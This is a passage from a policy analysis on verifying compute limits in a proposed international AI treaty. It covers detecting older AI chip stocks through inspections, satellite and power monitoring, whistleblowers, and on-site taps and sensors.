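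Monitoring what leaves a facility is harder for chips than it was for missiles. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh or x-ray large vehicles as they left. Missiles need large trucks, but thousands of accelerators could leave in ordinary freight. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do. The notes to the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, suggest identifying AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and matrix units, but inspectors would have to examine the chips closely to do so.

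Inspections also can't find a site that nobody suspects. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, but these help little with undeclared ones. Seals could still be useful for old chips that a state declares and stores, because they would let inspectors confirm that a locked room of Ascends was undisturbed without recounting the chips each time.

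Baker and colleagues note that states could also treat a refusal to let inspectors in as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That would help once there was a particular building to inspect.

### Power use and satellite images

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly from their power supply, size and waste heat. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. In their assessment, satellites are very useful for international checks at 10,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. Monitoring electricity use stops being useful somewhere between 10,000 and 1,000.

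Older chips would be somewhat easier to find than these figures suggest because they need more power for the same speed. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Huawei rated the first Ascend 910 at 310. For a stock of 10,000 Ascends:

10,000 × 310 watts = 3.1 megawatts

3.1 million ÷ 700 = about 4,400 H100s with the same power draw

Together they are only as fast as 3,200 H100s. The true load would be higher because the servers, cooling and network also need power, but it would still be below the size at which Scher and colleagues consider satellite detection reliable. A stock divided among several sites would be even harder to spot.

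A power load also has to stand out from its surroundings to be noticed. Scher and colleagues suggest checking aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which use enough electricity to mask a large data center. Older chips may be harder to detect in a known computing center, where high power use is normal. The center's electricity bill could help show how hard the machines were working, but not whether they were simulating the climate or training a language model.

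Chips in storage use no power, so satellites and electricity records could at best detect them after somebody switched them on. The chips could then reach the draft treaty's limit within weeks. 10,000 of the fastest Ascends would take 12 days at 30 percent utilization, or about three months at PanGu-Σ's utilization, which would leave much more time to notice them.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

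Information from people doesn't depend on how much power the chips use. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for international checks at every size from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. This rating is mostly a judgment, since no such program exists for AI chips. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively ready to use but say their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

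Old chips would probably require more people than new ones, because there would be more servers to maintain and aging equipment needs more repairs. Ten thousand Ascends fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, while H100s of the same total speed would fill 400. The operators would also need engineers who knew the software, and there may be few of them for the first-generation Ascend. Inspectors could ask former employees of the city centers where the machines went, which might be more productive than searching for a secret site.

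AI agents weaken this approach, because each programmer they replace is one fewer person who could report a violation. Agents can't swap a failed power supply, though, so somebody would still have to visit the machines.

Recent enforcement has not had the resources of an arms control agency. CSIS reported in 2025 that the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all kinds of sensitive goods worldwide. It also argues that US intelligence agencies helped with export control much more during the Cold War than they do now. The failure to notice the TSMC dies sooner therefore partly reflects how little effort governments were making. An agreement both sides considered vital would presumably get far more staff, although a determined state would also put more effort into secrecy than a smuggler could.

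### Monitoring equipment for existing sites

Once inspectors have found a group of old chips, they must still check how the owner uses them. Baker and colleagues propose attaching two kinds of monitoring device to existing chips. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the work the owner had declared. Sensors would measure power use so that inspectors could check whether the declared work accounted for all of that power.

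Both devices would need to be adapted to each chip family. Gaudi's ordinary Ethernet links may be the easiest to tap, whereas Google's TPUs use links Google designed itself. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest taps would require redesigned hardware next to the chips, which hardly anyone would develop for a 2021 machine unless a treaty required it.

Power sensors have a different weakness, which is that inspectors can't estimate training from electricity use unless they know how much training a chip can do with a given amount of electricity. For the first Ascend 910, the public evidence on large models is mainly one run at 2 to 4 percent utilization. If the chip can reach 20 or 30 percent, an estimate based on that run would miss most of the training. Inspectors would have to run their own tests before relying on the sensors.

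The treaty body would also need some of the old chips to verify declared work. One check is to repeat part of that work on machines that both sides trust and see whether the results match. Different makes of chip round numbers differently, so this check is most reliable on the same model of chip. The treaty body would therefore have to take its test machines from the stock it was monitoring.

These problems may be smaller than they appear. MIRI's *Announcing*, a call for research fellows, lists as an open question whether current chips are really too insecure for remote checks, or whether video surveillance could make up for their weaknesses. It also proposes research on strictly limiting the data that can leave each group of chips, so that groups can't train a model together. This restriction could work well for Ascend or Gaudi servers, which hold only eight chips each. It would be much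 less effective for a TPU v4 pod, whose 4,096 chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit in about five weeks without sending any data outside the pod. For the restriction to work there, inspectors would also have to disconnect the pod's racks from each other.
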